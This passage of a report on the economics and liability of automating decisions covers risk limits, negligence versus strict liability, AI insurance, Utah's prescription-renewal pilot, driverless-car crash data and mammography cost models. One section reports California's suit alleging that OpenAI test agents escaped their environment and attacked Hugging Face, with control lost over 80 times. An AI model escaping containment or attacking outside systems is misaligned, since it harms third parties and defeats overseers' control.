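The human-only baseline meets a limit of 2% a year, but partial deferral at 70% coverage exceeds it. To stay within the limit, the insurer could lower coverage to about 6.5%, or 650 documents a month. Automating those would save $3,900 a month, but running the system on all 10,000 documents would cost $2,000, and the added risk of a $5 million loss would cost about $3,400 on average. Declining to automate is therefore the better choice, even before fixed costs.

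With a limit of 1%, the human-only baseline also fails, as does every mix of people and system. A CVaR limit of $1 million has the same effect. Declining to automate would not help, so the insurer has to make its human process safer, accept more risk, pay someone else to carry the risk, or give up the line of business that produces the summonses.

A chance constraint set at $5 million doesn't distinguish a $5 million loss from a $500 million loss, whereas CVaR is higher for the larger loss.

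Both are hard to estimate from ordinary test data. *READY or Not* requires an upper confidence bound on CVaR to fall below the limit, and returns "insufficient evidence" if the sample has too few extreme cases. Its case study held back 375 cases for the final test, so a CVaR at the 99% level would be based on about four of them. The paper calculates the bound by repeatedly resampling the observed cases, which cannot produce a loss that never occurred in the sample. The rule of three gives a more realistic bound for a loss that nobody has seen.

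### Care and activity level

In the example so far, the insurer itself pays for the default judgment. Often the loss falls on someone else, such as a policyholder whose appeal goes to the wrong department and misses its deadline. Liability law determines how much of that loss the deployer must pay.

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared two legal rules by the incentives they give people to reduce accidents. Under negligence, people who cause harm pay only if they failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability they pay even if they were careful. The comparison depends on two decisions. One is how much care to take each time, which for a deployer means testing, monitoring and sending doubtful cases to people. The other is the activity level, or how often to do the activity at all, which for a deployer is the number of cases it automates, possibly zero.

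Let x be the cost of care per case, p(x) the probability of harm, and h the size of the harm. The best level of care, x*, minimizes x + p(x)h. Expected harm of p(x*)h remains even at that level, so automating a case is worthwhile for society only if the benefit exceeds x* + p(x*)h.

Under negligence, a deployer that takes care x* does not pay for the remaining harm, so it automates whenever the benefit exceeds x*. Under strict liability, it also pays for that harm, so it automates only when the benefit exceeds x* plus that harm.

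Suppose that automating an easy document saves the insurer $6 after all reasonable precautions, but exposes policyholders to a 1.4-in-a-million risk of a $5 million loss. The expected harm to them is $7, so each automated document makes society $1 worse off. Under negligence, an insurer that takes those precautions isn't liable for the loss, so it gains $6 per document and automates all of them. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the loss and would expect to lose $1 per document, so it declines to automate them.

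*Negligence and Insufficient Activity* uses driving to illustrate how negligence liability can lead to too much activity. A court will ask whether a driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to others. The article's own argument is that negligence can also lead to too little activity. If an expensive precaution is reasonable only for firms above a certain size, a firm may stay small to avoid having to take it. Similarly, a deployer might automate fewer cases than it should, to stay below the volume at which a court would expect a full monitoring program.

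Shavell's comparison leaves out some drawbacks of strict liability because it assumes that the legal system costs nothing to run and that everyone is risk-neutral. Lawsuits are expensive, and their cost can affect which option is cheapest, as it does in cost models of mammography. Strict liability can also distort the choice between people and machines. If a deployer must pay for all harm its AI system causes but only for harm its staff cause carelessly, it may keep people on a task even where they do more harm than the system would.

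Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, notes that courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, and argues that they are wrong to require the activity to be uncommon. If courts applied that requirement to AI, they would become less likely to impose strict liability as automation spread, even though the total harm would be growing.

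### Deployers that cannot pay

Strict liability works only if the deployer can pay. Legal economists call a party "judgment-proof" when its assets are smaller than the harm it may cause. Such a party can ignore the part of the loss that exceeds its assets.

If the firm in the example had only $1 million in assets, it could lose no more than that, so it would break even at a risk of 5.7 in a million instead of 1.14. At a true risk of 3 in a million, the expected harm is $15 per accepted document. The firm would count only $3 of that, less than its saving of $5.71, so it would automate. It would also spend too little on precautions, because it would weigh them against a $1 million loss. Fear of bankruptcy might make the firm more cautious, but bankruptcy would still cap what it pays to outside victims.

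Insurance can correct the problem. If the firm had to buy $5 million of cover at a premium of $15 per accepted document, it would decline to automate. But a firm with $1 million to lose has little reason to buy that much cover unless a law or a customer requires it. The insurer also has to know the risk, which could take decades to learn from claims records alone, and be able to pay if many of its customers suffer the loss at once.

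### What current law makes deployers pay

The best-known ruling on a deployer's liability involved a small sum. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February 2024), a passenger asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for people traveling after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly said that the passenger could apply for the discount after the trip. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

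The ruling makes the deployer responsible for ordinary errors, though it does not bind other courts. The tribunal found Air Canada negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. An airline that could prove it had tested its chatbot carefully might have won, leaving the passenger with the loss. Few customers would go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars, so even a negligent deployer pays for only some of its errors.

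The European Union's new Product Liability Directive comes closer to strict liability, but it mainly affects manufacturers. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable if a defect causes death, injury, property damage or loss of personal data files, even if the manufacturer was not careless. A deployer is normally not liable under the directive unless it substantially modifies the system. EU countries must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products that go on sale after that date.

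Several limits in the directive leave rare losses with the victims. Only individuals can claim, and purely financial losses do not count, so the directive would not help a policyholder who lost a payout because their appeal was misrouted. The victim has to show that the product was defective, although courts can presume a defect when the technology makes proof too difficult. A manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a country has removed that defense. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to bring negligence claims over AI, including claims against deployers.

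### Exclusions and dedicated cover

Many business insurance policies did not previously mention AI, so it was unclear whether they covered the harm it causes. Insurers have begun to exclude that harm. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy wording many US insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for other business policies, which applies to claims arising from almost any use of AI. A deployer whose policy includes such a clause must pay for large losses itself, and if it cannot, its victims bear them.

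Shared errors are a large part of the reason. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or more at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous losses caused by one AI provider's mistake.

Some companies sell insurance specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the startup Armilla began offering policies through the Lloyd's insurance market, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company began combining insurance with audits against its own safety standard. These firms test a system before they insure it, because there are too few past claims to base a price on.

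Testing can measure ordinary error rates, but like the insurer's own records, it has difficulty with one-in-a-million events. A policy's terms may also leave a large loss uncovered. Armilla's first policies were designed to pay when a system performed worse than it had in the initial assessment. Such a policy might not pay for a $5 million error by the document system if its error rate was still the 1% measured in testing.

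### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026 Utah let the company Doctronic start a pilot in which a chatbot renews existing prescriptions. The chatbot asks patients about side effects, other medicines and changes in their health, and passes difficult cases to a doctor. Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for AI, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for mistakes. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts have not worked out whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

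The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, protects the state from losses by requiring Doctronic to cover any claims against the two state offices involved. Injured patients keep all their legal remedies, and the state agrees not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals. Doctronic must have the financial resources to operate responsibly, but the agreement doesn't set a minimum amount or require insurance. If a patient's losses exceeded Doctronic's assets and any insurance, the patient would bear the rest.

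The agreement has three phases. Doctors review renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach the pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 patients afterward. After that, they check only 5% to 10% of renewals each month. If none of the 1,250 patients came to serious harm, the upper limit on the risk would be 0.24% by the rule of three, or about 1 in 400 patients. That limit would be too low for renewals that no doctor reviews first, because doctors can stop a harmful renewal in the first phase.

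The average also hides differences between drugs. The list of eligible drugs has 190 entries, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), so the first two phases would include fewer than seven patients per drug on average. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads the state's medical licensing board, pointed to blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer since the last visit. A trial of this size could easily miss a rare danger specific to one drug.

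In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. State officials refused, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That reason applies only to the first phase, when this review keeps the system's coverage at zero. The pilot has not yet tested what happens when the AI acts alone.

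Around the same time, according to a status update on the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Where doctors had disagreed with the AI, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Perrone reported in July that doctors were still reviewing every renewal and that Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon. The agreement was due to expire in late October 2026, but the state could extend it once, by up to 12 months.

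Utah controls the activity level directly instead of leaving it to liability law. The AI may not start new prescriptions, change treatments or renew controlled substances, and the state can end the pilot at any time. Officials have taken several drugs off the list of those the AI may renew, including one for irregular heartbeats. Direct control can work even if Doctronic could not pay for a large loss. But to set the right level, officials would have to weigh the benefits of automatic renewals against the risks, and so far they have little evidence on either.

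### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when AI agents the company was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from practices he considers risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

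The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. It relies on the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance (conduct that harms the community at large). These claims do not seek damages for Hugging Face, the victim, so even a complete victory for the state would not by itself repay the company.

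Much of the complaint alleges carelessness. It claims that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the attack was therefore foreseeable. A ruling on that basis would do little to settle what a careful company owes when something still goes wrong. The remedies could have broader effects, because a court order could restrict the testing itself, and having to give up the profits would make the activity less attractive even if nobody can quantify the harm.

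The complaint also describes errors that were far from independent. It alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A company that counted each agent as a separate trial would greatly overstate the evidence from its safe runs.

The case is still at the stage of allegations. Florida brought a broader case in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT's users. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts, including two for negligence and two for product liability. If a court ruled that ChatGPT is a product, OpenAI could be liable for harm caused by a defect without proof that the company had been careless. AI developers would then probably charge deployers more, and the price of a system would include some of the cost of harm that a careful deployer can now ignore.

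## The cost of not automating, and when waiting pays

People can sue an organization over an automated system it uses, but rarely over one it chose not to use. Declining to automate still causes losses, and some of them fall on the people waiting for the service.

### What a deployer loses by declining

The financial loss is the easiest to count. By declining to automate, the insurer would give up savings of $30,000 a month after fixed costs of $10,000 a month.

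Declining to automate also means accepting errors the system would have prevented, such as some of the doctors' misreadings of retinal images in the study by Raghu and colleagues.

Delay is harder to see, because it grows much faster than the workload. Suppose documents arrive at random and one clerk handles them in turn. In the standard queueing model, if the clerk is busy a share u of the time, the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the average handling time. If the clerk is busy 95% of the time, the average wait is 19 handling times. If a system took over a tenth of the documents, the clerk would be busy 85.5% of the time and the average wait would fall to about 6 handling times.

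When an office can't handle every request, declining to automate leaves some people without an answer. Suppose a legal advice office receives 130 requests a day and has staff for 100. Its lawyers answer correctly 98% of the time, and a system would do so 90% of the time. For the 30 people the lawyers can't serve, the system should be compared with no answer rather than with a lawyer's answer. It would give 27 of them a right answer and 3 a wrong one. The office should still decline to automate if a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as a right answer does good.

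Organizations often leave the losses from not automating out of the comparison. They already budget for human error, while a machine's error is new and can be blamed on a particular manager. The people a system would have helped are also harder to identify than the people it harms. For example, someone hit by a human driver doesn't know whether a driverless car would have avoided the crash.

### Harm caused and harm allowed

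There is also a moral reason to treat the two kinds of loss differently. Many people judge causing harm more severely than failing to prevent it, and the law often does too. In most common-law countries, a stranger who sees someone drowning has no general duty to help.

Suppose that driverless cars would cut a city's road deaths from 100 a year to 90. They might do this by saving 50 of the 100 but killing 40 people who would have been safe with human drivers. The cars are better if every death counts equally, but anyone who gives a death they cause more than 1.25 times the weight of a death they prevent should reject them.

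This argument is weaker for a deployer that already does the task. When the insurer's clerk misroutes a summons, the insurer has caused the harm, and the law generally holds employers responsible for mistakes their employees make at work. The insurer can therefore cause harm whether or not it automates. The argument is stronger for a regulator that keeps a product off the market, or for a company that would be entering a new line of work.

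### Driverless cars: the forecast

In 2016 Mark Rosekind, then head of the US road safety agency, argued against waiting for perfect driverless cars when 35,200 people had died on US roads the year before. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes how Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the policy institute RAND, set out to estimate how many lives could be lost by waiting.

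In RAND's 2017 *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, Kalra and Groves used a simulation to compare allowing driverless cars on sale when they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They ran 500 scenarios that varied when the cars arrived, how quickly people adopted them and how quickly they improved.

Releasing autonomous vehicles earlier rather than later saved more lives over 15 years in nearly all conditions, and over 30 years in all of them, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. The 30-year difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives, and exceeded half a million in some scenarios.

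A simplified calculation shows where such a gain can come from. Suppose that driverless cars do half of all driving as soon as the law allows them. If they are 10% safer than human drivers, they save 1,760 of the 35,200 lives lost each year, and if they are 90% safer, they save 15,840. Suppose also that they take 10 years to become 90% safer if they are on the road, but 15 years if companies can only test them. Over 30 years, early release then saves 96,800 more lives than waiting until the cars are 90% safer.

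Only 17,600 of those lives come from the first ten years of slightly safer driving. The other 79,200 depend on the better car arriving five years sooner. If a backlash against the early cars kept the better one off the road for more than about six years, early release would lead to more deaths overall. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how much cars improve from being on the road and on how the public reacts to their crashes.

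### Driverless cars: the record

Real crash data now exist for one company. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its safety page compares its crashes with a human benchmark for the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
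| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The company counts crashes regardless of fault. It had about 3 in total with serious injury or death, while the benchmark predicts about 58.

The benchmark uses police reports and traffic estimates from the counties where the taxis operate. It covers passenger vehicles on surface streets and gives more weight to the areas where the taxis drive most. It includes every kind of driver, so drunk drivers and people in old cars raise the human crash rate. Waymo defends this as a comparison with the status quo, which is the right baseline for a city deciding whether to admit the taxis. A taxi company deciding whether to replace sober professional drivers in new cars needs a stricter baseline, but Waymo says that no public data exist for a comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

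How to count unreported crashes is also disputed. Waymo must report even minor contact to the federal regulator, while people often don't call the police. The injury benchmark therefore assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The other two benchmarks have no such adjustment, which probably makes people look safer than they are. The benchmark also cannot adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night.

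When the total stood at 170 million miles, Hawkins (2026) reported that some safety advocates considered the data incomplete. The company does publish its mileage and a list of the crashes it counts, so outsiders can check the calculation. Most of these objections also could not explain a gap this large. A group of human drivers would need 82% fewer injury crashes than average to match the taxis.

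There is much less evidence on deaths, the outcome Kalra and Groves simulated. Americans drive 3.2 trillion miles a year, so the 35,200 deaths in Rosekind's figure amount to roughly 1.1 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause about 3 deaths in 271.3 million miles. By the rule of three, even a record of no deaths over that distance would barely show that the taxis were safer than human drivers.

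For injuries, though, these taxis are now more than 10% safer than human drivers. If the rates hold, every 100 million miles that people drive in place of these taxis will result in about 20 more crashes with serious injury or death and 310 more with some injury. A city would avoid fewer crashes if taxi rides replaced bus trips, or if empty taxis added to the traffic. The comparison excludes driving in snow and on freeways.

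The moral objection now also requires much larger weights. Even if human drivers would have avoided every injury crash involving a Waymo, a city would have to weigh each of those crashes 5.6 times as heavily as a crash prevented before declining made sense. For serious crashes, the figure is about 19.

### A weak baseline in medicine

Comparing a system with weak human performance can exaggerate the cost of declining to automate. Microsoft's MAI-DxO diagnoses patients by asking questions and ordering tests. It simulates a panel of clinical experts working on the case together, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

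In a study that *Science* published on October 22, 2026, Microsoft's AI diagnostic system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians working alone correctly diagnosed 22%, or 36% if they could use textbooks and online references, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

Even 36% is probably too low a baseline for a hospital, which would normally refer such puzzling cases to specialists. Microsoft did not test specialist teams. If they scored 75%, the system's lead would shrink to 8 diagnoses in 100, although it might still save the patient weeks of referrals. The results on more typical emergency cases, which need a specialist less often, are more relevant to an ordinary hospital. On those cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

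The patients in this study were simulated. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced the benchmark, in which a language model has the case file and reveals information when the doctor or the AI asks for it. No one was treated based on the answers, so the study cannot show how many patients would have been better off.

Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center came closer to practice by including real emergency cases. An OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors on these cases, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). Doctors had already treated the patients, so the model's answers could not affect their care. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' assessments.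 A hospital could reasonably wait for the results before deciding.

### A two-year example

Waiting can be the better choice even when deploying now has a positive expected value. Suppose the insurer is considering a system that would gain it $500,000 a year if it works as intended, but lose it $1.5 million a year if it has a hidden fault. The chance of a fault is 20%. The expected gain is

0.8 × 500,000 − 0.2 × 1,500,000 = $100,000 a year,

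or $200,000 over two years, ignoring interest. Suppose the insurer cannot go back once it has adopted the system, because its experienced clerks will have left.

Now suppose other firms' experience will show within a year whether the fault exists. If the insurer waits, it adopts the system in the second year only if there is no fault, for an expected gain of 0.8 × 500,000 = $400,000. By waiting, the insurer gives up $100,000 in the first year but avoids an expected loss of $300,000 in the second. The $200,000 difference is the option value of waiting.

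The answer changes if the insurer can withdraw the system, or if it can learn about the fault only by using the system itself:

| Expected gain over two years | Adopt now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible, information arrives anyway | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Irreversible, information comes only from use | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Reversible, information arrives anyway | $500,000 | $400,000 |
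| Reversible, information comes only from use | $500,000 | $100,000 |

Waiting is the best choice only in the first row, where the insurer cannot undo automation and will learn about the fault without adopting it. In that case, the insurer should also consider paying to make the decision reversible. Keeping enough clerks to restore the old process would raise its best expected gain from $400,000 to $500,000, so keeping them is worth up to $100,000.

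### Learning by deploying

The table uses a simplified version of the model in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024). Gans objects to advice to delay AI until people understand its harms, because some harms appear only when people use it. He calls finding harms through use "learning by doing" and contrasts it with "lab learning", which needs no deployment. Lab learning works well for drugs and building materials, but less well when people change their behavior in response to the AI, as students may when a chatbot can write their essays.

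His model also allows for a pilot. Let x be the share of documents that the insurer automates in the first year, and suppose that a fault, if there is one, comes to light with probability x. If the insurer sees no fault, it automates everything in the second year. If it sees one, it cannot reduce its use below x. The expected gain over two years, in thousands of dollars, is

100 + 400x − 300x².

The best pilot covers two-thirds of the documents and has an expected gain of about $233,000, more than either adopting fully or waiting. (The manuscript's printed formula for the best share would give 83%, but that does not follow from its own payoff equation.)

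A system with a negative expected value can be worth trying if the insurer can withdraw it. At a 30% chance of a fault, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. But if a full trial in the first year would reveal the fault, the insurer would keep the system for a second year only if it had none. There is a 70% chance of that, and the second year would then gain $500,000, so the expected gain over the two years is $250,000.

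These results hold when the trial can reveal the harm. A year of use is enough to measure an error rate of 1%, but showing that the insurer's $5 million loss is rare enough would take decades. Deploying to learn therefore makes more sense for common errors than for rare large losses.

Firms can also wait for each other. Each would prefer that another firm run the risky trial and share the results, but if they all wait, no one gets the results. A shared pilot, or a regulator that pays for one and publishes the findings, would avoid this.

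### How slow should adoption be?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. In the model, a "disaster" is the discovery that the technology has seriously damaging uses, after which some sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none will happen, so adoption should start slowly and speed up later.

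In their numerical example, the initial chance that a disaster will ever happen is 20%. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology then cannot stop using it. Damages range from one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

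If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. By the paper's formula, only about 3% of sectors should have switched after 20 years. If it grows 1.8 points faster, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth calls for slower adoption here because the technology's damages grow along with its abilities. When damages are small compared with output, faster growth favors faster adoption.

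Two assumptions make such long delays attractive. The first is that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so society gives up little by waiting in the early years. A deployer that could halve its costs today would give up much more. The second is that learning depends only on time, so the whole economy falls under the first row of the insurer's table. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might teach people how to use the technology safely, and suggest experiments in a few sectors as a subject for later work.

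The paper's result for private firms depends less on the exact numbers. Firms that bear only part of the damages adopt too quickly, and may adopt first in the sectors where the harm to others is greatest. The paper suggests taxing use of the technology, or temporarily banning it in the most dangerous sectors while allowing it in others. A deployer that ignores harm to outsiders likewise underestimates the value of waiting.

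### When a refusal needs a review date

A decision to wait can go out of date quickly. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. At the time, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its model Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%.

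An agent that fails on 59% of projects is still a poor candidate for full automation, but it may be worth trying first. Suppose a professional charges $600 for a project, running an agent costs $20, and checking its work reliably costs $60. If the agent succeeds with probability p, trying it first and paying the professional after a failure costs

80 + (1 − p) × 600.

Trying the agent first is cheaper than going straight to the professional when p is above 13.3%. In October 2025 p was 2.5%, so trying the agent first would have cost $665 and declining was right. Thirteen months later p was 41.3%, which lowered the cost to about $432. A firm that never reconsidered would then be paying $168 too much per project, if its projects resembled those in the index.

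How often to reconsider depends on the cost of another test and the cost of a late decision. Suppose a test costs R, there is a chance h each month that the system becomes worth adopting, and the deployer then loses s a month until it notices. With a test every T months, the deployer notices on average T/2 months late, so the expected monthly cost is approximately

R/T + h × s × T/2.

The cheapest interval between tests is T = √(2R/(hs)). If a test costs the insurer $10,000 (R), adoption would save $30,000 a month (s), and the monthly chance of a change is 5% (h), the insurer should test again after three or four months. If the monthly chance is 0.5%, it should wait almost a year. The formula is a rough guide, because progress in AI is uneven and a new model can justify an earlier test.

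A decision not to automate should have a review date if the reason for it could stop applying, such as when the system is too inaccurate, too expensive or too new for anyone to know its risks. Along with the date, the deployer should record what would reverse the decision, such as the 13.3% success rate in the freelance example. If the reason is a possible rare loss, a better average score is not enough to reverse the decision, and the deployer should look for new evidence about that loss or a way to limit it. If the reason is a law requiring a human decision, the deployer needs to reconsider only if the law changes.

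## Cost models fitted to real tasks

The mailroom and insurer examples used invented costs. For a few real tasks, researchers have put measured prices and error rates into similar formulas. Breast cancer screening is a well-studied case, and models from four countries differ on how much of the mammogram reading to give to an AI.

### A US model of mammogram reading

*Economics of AI and human task sharing for decision-making in screening mammography* (Ahsen, Ayvaci and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways for a US healthcare organization to screen mammograms. Under the human-only baseline, one radiologist reads each mammogram. Under partial deferral, which the paper calls delegation, an algorithm scores each woman's risk, clears those below a cutoff and sends the rest to a radiologist. Under full automation, the algorithm clears women below its cutoff and recalls the rest for further tests.

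Let c be the cost of a radiologist's reading, a the price of the algorithm per mammogram, f the cost of follow-up tests after a recall, and L the cost of litigation after a missed cancer. The costs per mammogram are then:

Human-only = c + (share recalled) × f + (share with a missed cancer) × L

Partial deferral = a + (share sent to a radiologist) × c + (share recalled) × f + (share with a missed cancer) × L

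Full automation = a + (share recalled) × f + (share with a missed cancer) × L

The recall rate and the rate of missed cancers differ between the options. Under partial deferral, the missed cancers include those the algorithm clears and those it passes on to the radiologist, who overlooks them.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Women with breast cancer (prevalence) | 0.127% |
| Reading by a radiologist, c | $167.04 |
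| Algorithm per mammogram, a | $5.96 to $42.59 |
| Follow-up after a recall, f | $1,223.90 to $2,612.46 |
| Litigation after a missed cancer, L | $756,156 to $1,157,866 |
| Cancers that radiologists catch | 85.6% |
| Healthy women that radiologists recall | 9.5% |

With the lower litigation cost and a mid-range follow-up cost, the human-only baseline comes to about $489 per mammogram. Reading accounts for $167 of that, follow-up for $184 and missed cancers for $138.

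Using the radiologist alone is the cheapest option when two conditions hold. First, employing the radiologist costs less than either clearing every woman or recalling every woman, which is the same test that decision curve analysis applies to a predictive model. Second, the algorithm is so poor at separating sick women from healthy ones that its savings don't cover its price and the cost of the extra cancers it misses.

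On these figures the radiologist is well worth employing, because clearing every woman would cost $960 per mammogram in litigation. But that result depends heavily on L, which Ahsen and colleagues define as an expected cost that allows for the chance that a patient sues and wins. The amounts they use are average malpractice payouts, which are right only if every missed cancer leads to a payout. If fewer than about 43% of missed cancers did, the organization's cheapest option would be to clear every woman without looking at her mammogram. This absurd result is possible because the formulas include the cost of lawsuits but leave out the women's health and the cost of treating cancers found late.

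### The test on 18 algorithms

Ahsen and colleagues then applied their approach to 25,657 mammograms that 18 algorithms had scored in the Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge, a contest held in 2016 and 2017. They resampled the data 100 times to match the national prevalence and searched for the cutoff that gave each algorithm the lowest cost.

When the algorithm and litigation were both cheap, partial deferral with the best algorithm lowered the cost per mammogram from $497.92 to $343.69, a saving of 31.0% (the paper prints both 30.1% and 31.1%). When both were expensive, the cost fell from $553.10 to $456.53, or 17.5%. In the expensive case, partial deferral was best with only four of the 18 algorithms. An organization offered one of the other 14 should have declined it, although the test counted statistical ties in favor of the human-only baseline.

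These savings are probably too high. The paper describes the $167.04 as the cost of a screening mammogram read by an expert, based on Medicare rates. That price appears to include taking the image, which the organization must pay for whether an expert or the algorithm reads it. If imaging made up $120 of the price and the algorithm cleared half the women, the true saving would be $60 lower per mammogram.

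The search also chose each cutoff after the outcomes were known, while a clinic has to set its cutoff in advance. At the national prevalence, 25,000 mammograms include only about 32 cancers, and missing one more raises the average cost by $30 per mammogram. A cutoff that happens to catch a few extra cancers in one sample can therefore look much better than it is.

On the other hand, the algorithms are about ten years old. The organizers offered $1 million for beating the radiologists, and none of the algorithms did. The best had an AUC of 0.857, meaning that it gave the higher risk score to the woman with cancer in 85.7% of pairs of one sick and one healthy woman. The paper's formulas can be used to estimate what a better algorithm would change, if risk scores follow the bell curves that the paper assumes:

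| AUC of the algorithm | Human-only | Partial deferral | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.857 | $489 | $371 | $591 |
| 0.93 | $489 | $298 | $398 |
| 0.98 | $489 | $223 | $203 |

These figures use the cheaper algorithm price, the lower litigation cost and the middle follow-up cost. With the contest's best algorithm, full automation costs more than using radiologists alone. At an AUC of 0.93, it costs less than radiologists alone, but partial deferral is still cheaper. Full automation becomes the cheapest option at an AUC of about 0.975. Ahsen and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists for any level of human accuracy and is higher when the experts are better.

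### Stricter liability for machines

US law has not settled whether a missed cancer costs more when an algorithm misses it than when a doctor does. A doctor's mistakes fall under negligence, while an algorithm, as a commercial product, may fall under stricter product liability rules. Ahsen and colleagues show that higher liability for machines can make it cheapest to use doctors alone, even when the algorithm is good enough to justify partial deferral under equal liability.

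If the organization uses the contest's best algorithm at the higher price of $42.59, partial deferral saves about $81 per mammogram with equal liability. If a cancer missed by the algorithm costs twice as much as one missed by a radiologist, the organization lowers the cutoff so that the algorithm clears fewer women, and the saving falls to $28. If it costs a little over three times as much, the saving disappears and the organization should decline to use the algorithm.

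The paper suggests that governments could use this effect to slow adoption until they know how to regulate AI. But the women gain nothing from the extra liability if the organization goes back to radiologists who miss just as many cancers. At the lower price of $5.96, the organization would keep using the algorithm even under much higher liability, because it could still clear the few women with the lowest scores.

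### A UK model that favors AI alone

*Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) reaches a different conclusion for the UK's National Health Service (NHS). The NHS invites women for a mammogram every three years from age 50 until they turn 71, and two people read each image. The paper's model simulates women's lives from age 50 under four ways of reading the images. It measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year in full health.

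| Who reads | Change in lifetime cost per woman | Change in QALYs per woman | Breast cancer deaths per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people (current practice) | – | – | 1,545 |
| One person and an AI | −£31.07 | +0.00019 | 1,506 |
| Two people and an AI | +£72.79 | +0.00023 | 1,491 |
| An AI alone | −£159.55 | +0.00009 | 1,535 |

At the NHS's usual value of £20,000 per QALY, AI alone had a 100% probability of being the most cost-effective option. However, the 95% interval for its effect on health runs from a loss of 0.00077 QALYs to a gain of 0.00094, so the model does not show that AI alone improves health.

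These two results are compatible because the health effects are tiny compared with the savings. A loss of 0.00077 QALYs is about seven hours of healthy life, which the NHS would value at £15.40. Even with that loss, AI alone would be worth £144 per woman. The loss would have to reach about three days of healthy life to cancel the saving.

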